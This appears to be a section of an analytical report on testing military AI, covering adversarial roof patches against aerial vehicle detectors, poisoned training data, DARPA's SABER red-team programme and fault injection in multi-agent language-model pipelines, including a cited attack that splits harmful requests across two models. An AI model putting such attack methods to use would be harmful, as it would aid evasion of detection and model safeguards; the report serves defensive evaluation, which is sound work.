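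| Pattern in the image | Score without added weather | Score with simulated weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | 34.2 |
| Random patch on roof | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| Optimised patch on roof | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Random strips around car | 27.3 | 18.0 |
| Optimised strips around car | 7.5 | 9.5 |

Simulated weather lowered the detector's score by 22 points without any attack. Some of that weather was extreme, as the darkening could go all the way to black. The score averages all seven treatments, so it does not show whether performance fell slightly in each or sharply in one or two.

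An optimised roof patch lowered the precision score by 50 points, and a random one lowered it by 36, almost three-quarters as much. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the optimised patterns rather than to covering part of the scene. Their results for objectness, the detector's confidence that an object is present, support this view. Objectness fell by an average of 73 percent with the optimised roof patch and 29 percent with the random one. Still, the drop in precision from random patches suggests that tarpaulins and painted roofs could also impair detection.

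The two measures again give conflicting results on whether simulating weather helps an attacker prepare a patch. Woo and Lee also optimised patches on images with simulated weather, and concluded from the objectness figures that this did not help and might even weaken the attack. But in all six comparisons, the detector's precision was lower with those patches than with the others. Testers therefore need to decide in advance which measure matters to the mission.

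In Woo and Lee's digital tests, strips around the car worked best, cutting objectness by 86 percent, but roof patches worked better on real cars parked in sunlight on the street. There, the roof patches reduced the average score to 25 to 29 percent of its value without a patch, while the strips reduced it to 43 to 75 percent. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch moves with the car and stays visible, whereas small errors of position or angle make the strips less effective. A tester who took only the best digital attack into the field would have underestimated the threat.

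Roof patches were less consistent in a car park filmed by a drone at 60 metres, where they left between 21 and 75 percent of the score, depending on the car and the light. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the system reports anything above 0.5, a patch that leaves 34 percent lowers the score to 0.31 and hides the car, while one that leaves 75 percent lowers it only to 0.68, so the system still reports the car. This assumes that every frame is close to the average. An average of 50 percent could also mean that the patch cut the score to zero in half the frames and had no effect in the rest.

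A tracker might cope with such gaps. If a patched car had an independent 20 percent chance of detection in each frame, the chance of at least one detection in 25 frames, or one second of video, would be 99.6 percent. The real figure would be lower, because the same patch appears in every frame and the detections are therefore not independent. Frame-by-frame averages are not enough to calculate it, and the study did not include a tracker.

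There is also less physical evidence than the two publications suggest. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, had already tested patches of the same sizes, from the same heights, in scenes with the same names. Woo and Lee cite that study in the heading of their table of physical results, so the figures may come from it, and it is unsafe to treat the two as independent confirmation. The physical data consist of 7,351 frames of three cars, which is less than five minutes of video at 25 frames a second. Du and colleagues did show clear effects in individual cases. For example, one car's score fell from 0.914 to 0.288 when they laid strips around it. Together, the studies establish that a printed pattern can hide a car from this detector at up to 60 metres. They provide little evidence about current detectors, greater heights or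 systems that also use thermal cameras and radar.

### Poisoned training data

Military developers often have too few images and models of their own, so they start from public ones, which an enemy can tamper with. In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues examined this threat at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They assembled MilCivVeh, a set of 1,456 public images containing 2,438 labelled civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to "military truck", so that a detector trained on them would learn to associate the patch with military trucks.

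They trained two detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, with nine patch sizes. The ranges below cover all nine sizes. F1 combines the share of objects that the model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The attack succeeds when the model mislabels an object in a patched test image as a truck.

| Detector | Training images poisoned | F1 on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
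| YOLOv3 | none | 94.2% | n/a |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77–86% | 17–29% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62–75% | 35–52% |
| YOLOv10 | none | 94.9% | n/a |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 88–92% | 5–10% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 80–86% | 17–39% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 65–77% | 37–50% |

An attacker would struggle to use this method unnoticed. It succeeded about half the time only with 40 percent of the training images poisoned, which also lowered the model's score on clean images by 18 to 32 points. Any buyer with a correctly labelled test set would notice that drop. Poisoning 20 percent was less conspicuous but succeeded at most one time in ten. The attacker also has to change labels, which someone who only paints patches on buildings cannot do.

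The patch may not have caused the errors. Liezenga and colleagues found that, in many cases, the poisoned models mislabelled clean images as trucks about as often as patched ones. They suspect that the models simply learned from the wrong labels. Patch size made no consistent difference, which fits that explanation. Training another model with the same wrong labels but no patches would separate the two effects. Until someone does that, the experiment is better evidence of the harm from bad labels, which analysts can also introduce by mistake, than of a working backdoor. The researchers warn that subtler attacks on image classifiers need less poisoned data and don't change the labels, and could be much more dangerous if someone adapts them to object detectors.

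The team also built a defence, AutoDetect, which uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. A network trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds unfamiliar patterns badly, so AutoDetect looks for the small area with the largest error. On MilCivVeh, it gave a randomly chosen poisoned image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one 94.1 percent of the time. The figure was 90.2 percent for an existing patch-finding method and 53.8 percent for a method from factory inspection, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

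With its standard settings on a large civilian dataset, AutoDetect did no better than chance at detecting patches 10 pixels wide. Yet a 10-pixel patch produced the highest attack success rate, 39 percent, on YOLOv10 with 30 percent poisoning. If the wrong labels caused that result, missing the patch matters less, but a tool that looks only for patches would miss the labels too. The researchers added every patch digitally, so nobody yet knows how AutoDetect would handle a printed and photographed patch.

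### The Pentagon's shared testing tools

Until recently, each military laboratory tended to write its own test software, which made results hard to compare. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office set up the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, or JATIC, to supply common tools, many of them open source. The tools are mainly for testing models that classify images or detect objects in them. A shared interface called MAITE lets testers connect a model, a dataset and a measure of performance without rewriting code for each combination.

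The Natural Robustness Toolkit simulates changes in the camera and the conditions, so a tester can estimate how a detector would perform with a cheaper lens or from a greater height. HEART generates adversarial inputs and patches. It extends the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the public library from which Liezenga and colleagues took their main patch. DataEval checks datasets for duplicates, gaps and drift.

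With JATIC's common tools, two programme offices can apply the same image corruption at the same strengths and compare the resulting performance curves. They can also repeat the tests with little effort whenever a supplier updates a model. But testing a model on stored images leaves out the data link, the tracker, the other sensors and the crew. JATIC is therefore best used for screening, and a clean result is no evidence that the assembled system will withstand an enemy.

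### DARPA's SABER programme

With SABER, DARPA is trying to run these attacks on complete systems in the field. In its call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA treats laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks can achieve and asks how close they come to it in practice. The bound probably holds for any single attack, since the laboratory gives it ideal conditions, but it may not hold for an enemy who combines several, because hardly anyone has tried that even in the laboratory.

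In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a slide briefing for bidders, programme manager Bastian (2025) set out the programme's hypothesis that a red team equipped with the latest physical, adversarial-AI, cyber and electronic-warfare techniques can assess battlefield AI more effectively than a team without them. (Electronic warfare uses radio or other emissions to jam or deceive sensors and links.) Because the hypothesis compares red teams, the programme could confirm it without establishing how vulnerable military AI is in general.

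Bastian marks eight places where an attacker could disturb a typical pipeline:

1. the surroundings, which an attacker can alter so that the system collects misleading training data;
2. the sensors themselves;
3. the feed from the sensors to the data store;
4. the database of training data;
5. the model, which an attacker can alter directly;
6. the feed that supplies the model with data during a mission;
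7. the model's responses, which an attacker can probe to learn about the model or its training data;
8. the scene during a mission, where an attacker can place a patch or the trigger for a backdoor.

The two laboratory studies cover only the fourth and eighth items on the list. The list also includes weaknesses that arise long before a mission, so a red team that first sees a system on the test range may be too late to test them. DARPA plans to include a working pipeline for retraining models and to test it with poisoned data.

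In the first of SABER's two exercises, an autonomous ground vehicle drives cross-country to a goal while the red team tries to reduce its average speed. The vehicle will probably carry ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the second, the red team tries to stop autonomous helicopter-style drones from completing reconnaissance or strike missions. The drones will probably have only ordinary and thermal cameras, so a patch that fools one camera may affect a drone much more than the ground vehicle.

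Each exercise lasts nine months, with week-long experiments in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The red team uses only existing tools in month 1, to set the baseline, and adds new ones in the later experiments. In principle, it receives no passwords, model files or ready-made backdoors. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the experiments will vary the red team's access, from complete knowledge of the model to almost none. Comparing the results may be the most useful part of the programme, because it would show how much the laboratory results depend on knowledge an enemy might not have.

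By month 9 the red team will have both better tools and eight more months of experience with the same vehicle. The published plan describes no second team that gains the same experience with the old tools, so any improvement could come from either. The rules also let the red team break into a computer to corrupt the AI's view of the road, but not to take over the steering directly. This isolates weaknesses in the AI but leaves out a route that an enemy would use if it were easier.

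### Scoring the red team

DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness with a single number:

*R* = 1 / (*θ*P·*P* + *θ*T·*T* + *θ*C·*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, which DARPA rescales to between 0 and 1. The weights *θ* sum to 1 and reflect how much each quantity matters in a given exercise. A strong, quick and cheap attack makes all three quantities small and *R* large. The goals are to raise *R* above its month-1 baseline by 10 percent in month 3, 20 percent in month 6 and 40 percent in month 9.

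In an invented example, the vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres an hour, and the baseline attack slows it to 16, so *P* is 0.8. Time and cost are both 0.6. With weights of 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost, the sum is 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.7, and *R* is 1/0.7, or 1.43. The last column shows how slowly the vehicle would have to travel to meet each goal if time and cost stayed the same.

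| Month | Goal | *R* | Vehicle's speed under attack (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | baseline | 1.43 | 16.0 |
| 3 | +10% | 1.57 | 13.5 |
| 6 | +20% | 1.71 | 11.3 |
| 9 | +40% | 2.00 | 8.0 |

The red team could also reach 2.00 without slowing the vehicle further, by cutting time and cost from 0.6 to 0.2 each. That would help an attacker, but a commander who saw only *R* could not tell it from an attack that halved the vehicle's speed again. Because DARPA may change the weights and scales between exercises, *R* is also a poor way to compare the ground vehicle with the drones.

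An average speed can hide runs in which the vehicle stopped completely. Suppose one attack slows the vehicle to 16 kilometres an hour in all ten runs, while another has no effect in eight runs and stops the vehicle in the other two. Both give an average of 16 and a *P* of 0.8. The first attack makes a convoy late, but the second leaves a vehicle stranded in front of the enemy, who will try to recreate the conditions that caused it. Speed also doesn't measure safety, so a vehicle that drives fast past an obstacle it failed to see scores as well as one that had a clear road. Testers should publish the result of every run, or at least the worst ones, beside the average.

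Bastian's slides appear to reverse *P* for the drones. They define *P* as performance with the attack divided by performance without it, but the accompanying table divides the mission failure rate by the success rate. Suppose drones normally complete 90 percent of missions and an attack cuts that to 30 percent. By the table's formula, *P* is 70/90, or 0.78. A weaker attack that left 80 percent of missions intact would give 20/90, or 0.22, and so a higher *R*, which means the red team would score better for a less effective attack.

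DARPA clarifies the definition in its call for bids, where *P* is performance under attack divided by normal performance and lies between zero and one. The red team's stated aim is to reduce the drones' success rate. The strong attack therefore has a *P* of 30/90, or 0.33, and the weak one 80/90, or 0.89, which ranks them correctly. The slides' version can also exceed one, for instance when an attack makes 95 percent of missions fail. The table was probably mislabelled.

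A related problem is that the slides call 1/*R* a proxy for operational security risk. With *P* defined correctly, 1/*R* falls as attacks become stronger, faster and cheaper, even though the risk to the system rises. *R* would be the more sensible proxy.

### SABER's progress so far

DARPA had expected to start in November 2025, but the first contracts date from February 2026. HigherGov (2026), a site that tracks US government contracts, lists one that attracted 51 bids and runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems. BidPulsar, another contract tracker, lists $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part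 in field tests.

If the work followed the published schedule, counted from February, the ground-vehicle exercise would have begun in June 2026. Its first three experiments would have finished by the end of November, with the fourth due in February 2027 and the drones to follow from March. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026. The full results may never be published, since much of the work is secret and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish. DARPA's statement that the security risks of battlefield AI remain largely unknown is therefore still the best public summary of the field evidence.

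### Testing the model or the system

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most AI red teams now look for flaws in a finished model and neglect the people, software and organisations around it. They trace red teaming to the Prussian army's war games in the early nineteenth century, and argue that it was meant to challenge a plan's assumptions. They want red teams to examine seven stages in a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

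Majumdar and colleagues focus mainly on generative AI, but the military cases in the public record fit their argument well. A red team that questioned Patriot's design assumptions might have asked what would happen if a crew left the battery running for four days. One that examined maintenance of the targeting database might have asked who removes a building when its use changes. Neither question involves an attack on a model. However, Majumdar and colleagues offer no experimental evidence that teams with this wider remit find more serious faults, and covering everything from the first idea to retirement could overstretch a small team. They also acknowledge that cybersecurity practices may not transfer fully to AI.

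Bastian, the SABER manager, shares part of the criticism. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he said of earlier work that "it's been overly focused on the model". SABER's eight points of attack partly address this. The programme still starts with systems that are already built, and it excludes defence, although the red team will share its findings with the developers.

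The Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the more practical proposal of building on existing cyber red teams. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. All of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. But none of the AI papers reported a preparatory agreement, scanning for ways in or a conventional break-in, which are normal steps for a cyber team. These figures suggest that the two groups rarely work together, although many working red teams publish nothing.

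Cyber teams have established rules of engagement, methods for imitating particular enemies, and procedures for reporting flaws to the people who can fix them. AI specialists know how models fail, including which failures have no quick fix. A programmer can often close a conventional security hole with a few lines of code, but researchers have studied adversarial images for more than a decade without finding a general defence. After a successful attack, the owner of a military system may therefore have to add a second sensor, require a human check or restrict where the system operates instead of patching the software.

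Sinha and colleagues discuss the opposing view that AI differs in kind from ordinary software, and that borrowing cybersecurity's structures could hold back a fast-changing field. They reply that attackers ignore the distinction and take the easiest path. Secure components can also be vulnerable when combined, and careful controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. This reply is persuasive for complete military systems, where one attack may combine a patch, a jammed link and a stolen password. It is less persuasive for the early study of a new kind of model, where specialists may learn more by working on the model alone. Teams that attack chains of language models face further problems, because one model's output becomes another's instructions.

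### Following the same attacks into the field

The best evidence would come from testing the same attacks at every step from the laboratory to a crewed system. Researchers would choose perhaps twenty attacks, with random patterns and ordinary bad weather as controls. They would test each attack and control on stored images, then with real objects and the real camera on a test range, then against the complete system with its tracker and other sensors, and finally with a crew making decisions. At every step they would count the runs in which the mission would have failed, so that they could compare the results.

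In a hypothetical case, an attack might succeed in 80 percent of runs on stored images, 40 percent on the range, 10 percent against the complete system and 4 percent with a crew. Results like these for one attack would not be much use for prediction. Results for twenty attacks would show whether those that do best in the laboratory also do best in the field, which was not the case for the patches on and around cars. Small field trials would still reveal little about attacks that rarely succeed.

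Adding two red teams would make the trial more informative. Comparing the first team with a second that had as much practice but only the old tools would let researchers separate the value of new techniques from that of experience. A third team should be free to attack any part of the system. If it consistently attacked the radio link instead of the AI, weaknesses in the AI would not be the most urgent to fix, however striking they looked in the laboratory.

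SABER already has the vehicles, the ranges and a plan to vary access, and DARPA could release success rates for each step without naming the systems or describing the attacks. If the rates fell by similar proportions across systems, testers could use cheap laboratory results to decide which field trials to run. But if they varied as much as the roof patches' results did from car to car, every new model would need its own field trials. A force that aims to adopt new models within 30 days would rarely have time to finish them.

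## Testing pipelines built from language models and agents

An object detector takes in an image and returns labels, and its job doesn't change during a trial. An AI agent chooses what to look up, keeps notes on what it finds and hands work to other agents in ordinary language. Because agents act on each other's work, results from testing each one alone may not hold for the group. The group's behavior may also change as the agents add to their notes, so results for the group may soon be out of date.

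### What the Pentagon is fielding

The Pentagon announced Agent Network, its main project of this kind, on 25 June 2026, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The Chief Digital and AI Office leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The project builds on Palantir's earlier work for the Maven Smart System and on agent-coordination software from the company Lumbra.

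The department says Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously, and promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. Its announcement does not include test methods or results, or describe how the agents pass work to one another. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

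The Pentagon is also adopting agents for office work. Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reported in March that Google's Gemini agents would automate routine tasks across a workforce of three million, starting on unclassified networks and later expanding to classified ones.

### Eight assumptions behind existing tests

Richard and colleagues asked whether existing test methods could support a promise like the one made for Agent Network. They drew 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions and argue that seven common properties of agents weaken all of them.

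| Testers assume that | Agents weaken this because |
|---|---|
| they can sort behaviour into classes and test one case from each | agents devise new actions to reach a goal |
| they know the inputs in advance | agents choose which sources to query |
| the set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | agents can gain tools and helpers in service |
| repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | each step affects the next, and memory can carry over |
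| results stay valid until someone declares a change | new memories change behaviour without a new software version |
| the objective stays the same | agents change priorities as the situation changes |
| a part's test results predict its behaviour in the whole | one agent's free text becomes another's input |
| a person can notice and stop bad behaviour | delegation speeds up activity and makes it harder to follow |

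The first assumption fails for an agent that reassigns units. In one example, the agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the main attack's screening unit an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts cases by type would class both as reassignments and might test only the first.

The fifth assumption fails when an agent maintains a picture of the sea across changes of watch. The agent passes on its own inferences along with the sensor observations, and the relieving officer cannot tell them apart. The software version has not changed since the test, so nothing prompts anyone to test again.

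Richard and colleagues ran no experiments and based this argument on how agents work. They used public documents, so classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps, and formal documents tend to leave out what experienced testers do in practice. They also interviewed about a dozen experts found through personal contacts. Many of the remedies they propose come from preprints, and nobody has tried them in command and control. They identify the eighth assumption, about human supervision, but do not assess it.

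Some experimental evidence supports the seventh. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), cited by Richard and colleagues, attacked two models that each complied with harmful requests less than 3 percent of the time. By splitting the work between the models, they obtained unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time. Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write that a group of agents can make its members' existing failures more or less common, and can also fail in ways that no single agent could.

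When separate agents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance, each plan may be sound on its own but conflict with the others. For example, the supply plan may assume that a brigade is in the north on Tuesday while the strike plan assumes that it is in the south. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this conflict. Officers used to catch such conflicts when they discussed their plans with one another, but those discussions have been replaced by an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks and combines the results.

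### Altering the messages between agents

The most direct test is to inject faults where one agent hands work to another. Testers record a successful run, alter one message in it, let the downstream agents continue, and trace the error through to the final recommendation.

Richard and colleagues suggest using a list of known failures as a coverage target when choosing which alterations to make. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 failure modes in three groups, drawn from records of agents working on civilian tasks. The military examples in the last column are invented.

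| Group | Failure modes | Example of a fault to inject |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Disobeying the task; disobeying the role; repeating steps; losing earlier conversation; not knowing when to stop | Remove the line that restricts the search to one sea area |
| Coordination between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against its own reasoning | Delete the warning that a report is six hours old |
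| Checking | Stopping too early; checking incompletely; checking wrongly | Mark an unchecked position as checked |

Testers can create these faults from templates or reuse real failures from earlier trials. They can then report how many of the 14 modes they injected at each handoff and how many the system caught. The list comes from older models and civilian work, and Cemri and colleagues do not claim that it is complete. For example, it does not cover failures caused by an enemy.

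The checking group may be the best place to start. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to newer models and found that wrong checks separated failed runs from successful ones more clearly than any other mode. With Gemini-3-Flash, wrong checks appeared in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 94 percent of failed runs and 50 percent of successful ones, where they did no lasting harm.

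Sorting thousands of runs by hand is slow, so researchers often have another language model label the failures. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that model judges can disagree about the cause of a failure even when they see the same output and the same correct answer. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 percent. Model judges are therefore too unreliable to certify a system, though they are useful for picking out runs that a person should read.

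In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how message faults affect small groups of agents carrying out 100 civilian tasks, such as repairing software and running an online shop. They ran each task three times under each condition, with and without a fault, and 15,882 of the faults reached their target. Most of the faults affected the message in which a worker agent hands its evidence to the agent that checks it. They removed parts of the message, changed its meaning, replaced it with an old copy, delivered it too late or stopped it from arriving.

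The task failed in 80.2 percent of the runs with a fault. That figure overstates the effect of the faults, since some tasks also failed without one. For some tasks, a correct answer also counted as a failure if it lacked the expected supporting evidence. That standard is strict for a shopping task but reasonable for targeting, where a commander needs to know what evidence supports a recommendation.

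About a fifth of the failures with complete records gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The share was 76 percent when part of a message was missing, 26 percent when its meaning had changed, and zero when the evidence never arrived. Work stops when a message is missing entirely, but the next agent carries on with an incomplete one because it still looks like a message.

About 3 percent of runs with a fault succeeded when the evidence passed along a single chain of agents or through a supervisor, compared with 53 percent when a second route carried the same evidence directly to the agent making the final decision. However, most of the injected faults hit the one stage where the second route could help. When a fault occurred before the worker had gathered its evidence, both routes carried the same incomplete evidence, and the arrangements performed within 0.7 percentage points of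 each other.

The second route also barely reduced silent failures, which fell from 17.6 to 16.6 percent of runs. It mostly removed failures that operators would have noticed. In a smaller experiment with damaged evidence, every run with the second route succeeded. A tester who scored only the final answer would have passed the system, even though an agent had accepted wrong evidence in 97 percent of those runs.

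Changing the model recovered at most 4.5 percent of the failed runs, while adding the second route recovered 19 to 27 percent. Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models, all well behind the best current ones, and a stronger model might flag a missing field more often. Still, a force that replaces its model every few months should not expect the new one to fix a badly arranged pipeline.

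### How a wrong position gains authority

An error can become more convincing as agents pass it on. In an invented example, a drone operator looking through smoke reports a possible artillery battery at a crossroads, but the battery is two kilometres away. The commander's staff had put the chance of a battery at the crossroads at one in three, and such a report is three times as likely when a battery is there as when none is. The report therefore raises the odds from 1:2 to 3:2, a probability of 60 percent.

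The first agent summarises the report as "artillery battery at the crossroads", leaving out the mention of smoke and the word "possible", and saves the summary in shared memory. The second agent, which maintains the map, reads both the report and the summary and counts the summary as a second source. The third agent, which drafts options for the commander, reads the report, the summary and the map entry and counts them as three sources.

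| Agent | What it passes on | Times it counts the report | Odds | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Battery at the crossroads | 1 | 3:2 | 60% |
| Map | Battery at the crossroads, two sources | 2 | 9:2 | 82% |
| Options | Confirmed battery at the crossroads, strike recommended | 3 | 27:2 | 93% |

There is still only one observation, and it supports only 60 percent confidence. If the pipeline offers strike options when confidence is above 90 percent, the error pushes confidence past that threshold at the third agent. The commander then sees a confirmed target and has no reason to ask about smoke. A test of any one agent could miss the error, because each agent handles its inputs sensibly if they are independent sources.

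*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar result from an experiment, in which a chain of forecasting agents arrived at a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. This is only one case, but the mechanism is the same.

To test whether a pipeline amplifies an error, testers would plant a wrong position in the first message. At every handoff, they would record the position, the stated confidence, and the number of separate observations supporting the position. If confidence rises at a handoff while the number of observations stays at one, that handoff amplifies the error.

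Testers should also have the drone operator correct the false position, a minute later in some runs and ten minutes later in others, when all three agents have already used it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that the main problem is often the failure to correct a mistake rather than the mistake itself, because agents may keep their old answer after receiving new evidence. In this pipeline, the first agent might update its summary while the strike option stays on the commander's screen.

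A second copy of the message would not help, since it would come from the same glance through smoke. Zhou and colleagues found that forwarding damaged evidence again did not repair it, but a check followed by a fresh look at the source could restore the correct information. This method failed when the same fault affected every route to the evidence. The pipeline could also attach an identifier to each original observation and count identifiers instead of messages, which would keep the estimate at 60 percent.

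### Separating a fault's effect from ordinary variation

Fault-free runs vary more as the chain of agents gets longer. If each step has a 97 percent chance of going the usual way, independently of the others, 74 percent of ten-step runs follow the usual path, but only 22 percent of fifty-step runs do. Testers need to measure that variation before they can attribute a changed recommendation to an injected fault.

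Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, measured this variation by comparing set-ups that should have behaved alike. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the same 100 customer-service tasks under different schemes for sharing notes about earlier failures. On the first attempt there were no notes to share, yet one scheme beat another by 10 percentage points, and another pair differed by a statistically significant 18 points. When they repeated the experiment, the first gap fell to zero and the second became 3 points in the opposite direction.

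They then looked at ten published results on methods for coordinating agents. Seven of the ten reported gains were smaller than 12 points, the upper end of the range that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy considered plausible for their cleanest comparison. Richard and colleagues take this to mean that tests of assembled systems may be unable to detect the effects they are meant to measure.

The evidence does not fully support that claim. The ten results come from eight papers that used other models and tasks, and nobody re-ran them for the comparison. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call their list motivation, "not a verdict on the underlying systems". In smaller trials of 30 tasks, they found gaps of about zero on airline bookings and up to 20 points with another model. Each force would therefore have to measure the variation in its own pipeline.

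The number of runs needed to detect an effect rises steeply as the effect gets smaller. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculated this number for a system that succeeds half the time and a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. A matched test runs the same tasks under both conditions.

| Difference in success rate | Tasks per condition, unmatched | Tasks per condition, matched |
|---|---|---|
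| 5 points | 1,565 | 1,003 |
| 10 points | 388 | 249 |
| 15 points | 170 | 110 |
| 20 points | 93 | 61 |

These numbers are manageable for software running alone. Injecting all 14 failure modes at each of five handoffs makes 70 faults, and 250 matched runs for each fault make 17,500 runs. If a run takes two minutes and 20 run at once, the campaign takes a little over a day. Officers could not make the decisions in that many runs, so testers would have to use the automated runs to choose a few faults for trials with a crew.

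With 70 comparisons and the usual 5 percent standard for significance, three or four faults will appear to have an effect even if none does, so testers need a stricter standard or a second round of tests. They also have to restore the agents' saved memory to the same state before every run. Otherwise the agents may learn from one trial how to handle the next, and the trials will no longer be independent.

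A fault that lowers the success rate by one point would not show up in 250 runs, but the extra failures might all be strikes on the wrong building. Testers should therefore count the worst outcomes separately.

### Replaying runs, varying memory and keeping a frozen copy

Once testers know that a pipeline's behaviour has changed, they need to find out why. Richard and colleagues describe three methods for finding the cause, each of which keeps most of the system unchanged.

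Replay starts with a complete recording of a run, including every model response, tool output and retrieved document. Testers then re-run it, using the recorded responses instead of live ones up to a chosen point, so everything before that point is identical. They change one thing there, such as the age of a report, and let the later agents run live. They can estimate the effect of the change by repeating this with and without it.

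Fault injection requires good recordings. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that injects delays and other faults into messages and model calls. It marks each fault in the record of the step it affected, so an analyst can see which delays the testers caused.

If the change leads an agent to query a database it did not query in the original run, the replay has no recorded answer to return. Testers then have to connect the live database, which may have changed since, or stop the run. Replay therefore works best for small changes near the end of the chain.

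Testers keep the model, tools and task the same and change only the notes stored in the agent's memory. The first set of notes might be empty, the second might hold a week of accurate notes, and the third might be identical to the second except for one outdated entry. If the recommendations differ between the second and third sets by more than ordinary variation, the outdated entry is responsible. Runs with the empty set show whether the agent would have made the mistake without any memory.

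In the real system, an agent may have thousands of notes, too many for testers to remove one at a time. Testers need each note labeled with its source and date so that they can remove whole groups, such as everything inferred during one night watch. The pipeline has to write those labels when it creates the notes, but Richard and colleagues report that few deployed systems do so.

A force can measure how much a system's behavior has changed since certification by keeping a frozen copy with the certified model, settings and starting memory. At regular intervals, the force gives the copy a sample of the inputs that the fielded system has received and compares the two sets of outputs.

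The comparison needs a baseline, because even two runs of the frozen copy will disagree on some cases. If the copy agrees with itself on 90 percent of cases and with the fielded system on 88 percent, there is little sign of change. If agreement with the fielded system falls to 70 percent, that system has changed. The change may be an improvement, for example if the system has learned that a bridge is down, so someone has to read the cases where the two disagree and judge which output was right.

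A fixed copy has an advantage over monitoring software that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour, because a slow decline can become part of that baseline. But the force must be able to keep the old model running. If a company hosts the model and retires it, the force loses the reference.

### Rewording a simulated crisis

Simulated crises let researchers measure how sensitive a model's military advice is to the wording of its instructions. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five language models for open-ended advice. For most models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the model's built-in randomness did. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is useful mainly as a demonstration of the method.

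*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) varied the deadline across 21 simulated nuclear crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when there was a deadline. Each pair of models played only a few games with each type of deadline, so ordinary variation could account for part of the difference. The result still suggests that tests without deadlines could miss this kind of escalation.

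A test for a military pipeline would need to include some changes to the input report that should affect the recommendation and some that should not. Writing a date in another format should leave the recommendation the same, while replacing "confirmed" with "possible" should make it more cautious. A tester who measures only consistency would give a perfect score to a system that recommends a strike regardless of what the report says, because its recommendation never changes.

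*ReliabilityBench* (2026) offers a useful scale for the harmless changes, though it tests single agents on civilian tasks. Its light setting replaces words with synonyms, reformats dates and reorders constraints. Its medium setting adds distracting details, paraphrases and mid-task corrections. It ran each configuration only twice, far too few times to detect a 10-point difference, so a military version would need many more repetitions.

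### One certificate or many narrow approvals

The case against certifying agents only once is strong in principle. Their memory, tools and partners can all change after the test, and experiments by Zhou and colleagues show that rearranging the same agents can change the outcome more than replacing the model. Older systems had the same problem to a lesser degree, since a single certificate would have been a poor guide to Patriot's performance once crews ran it for days.

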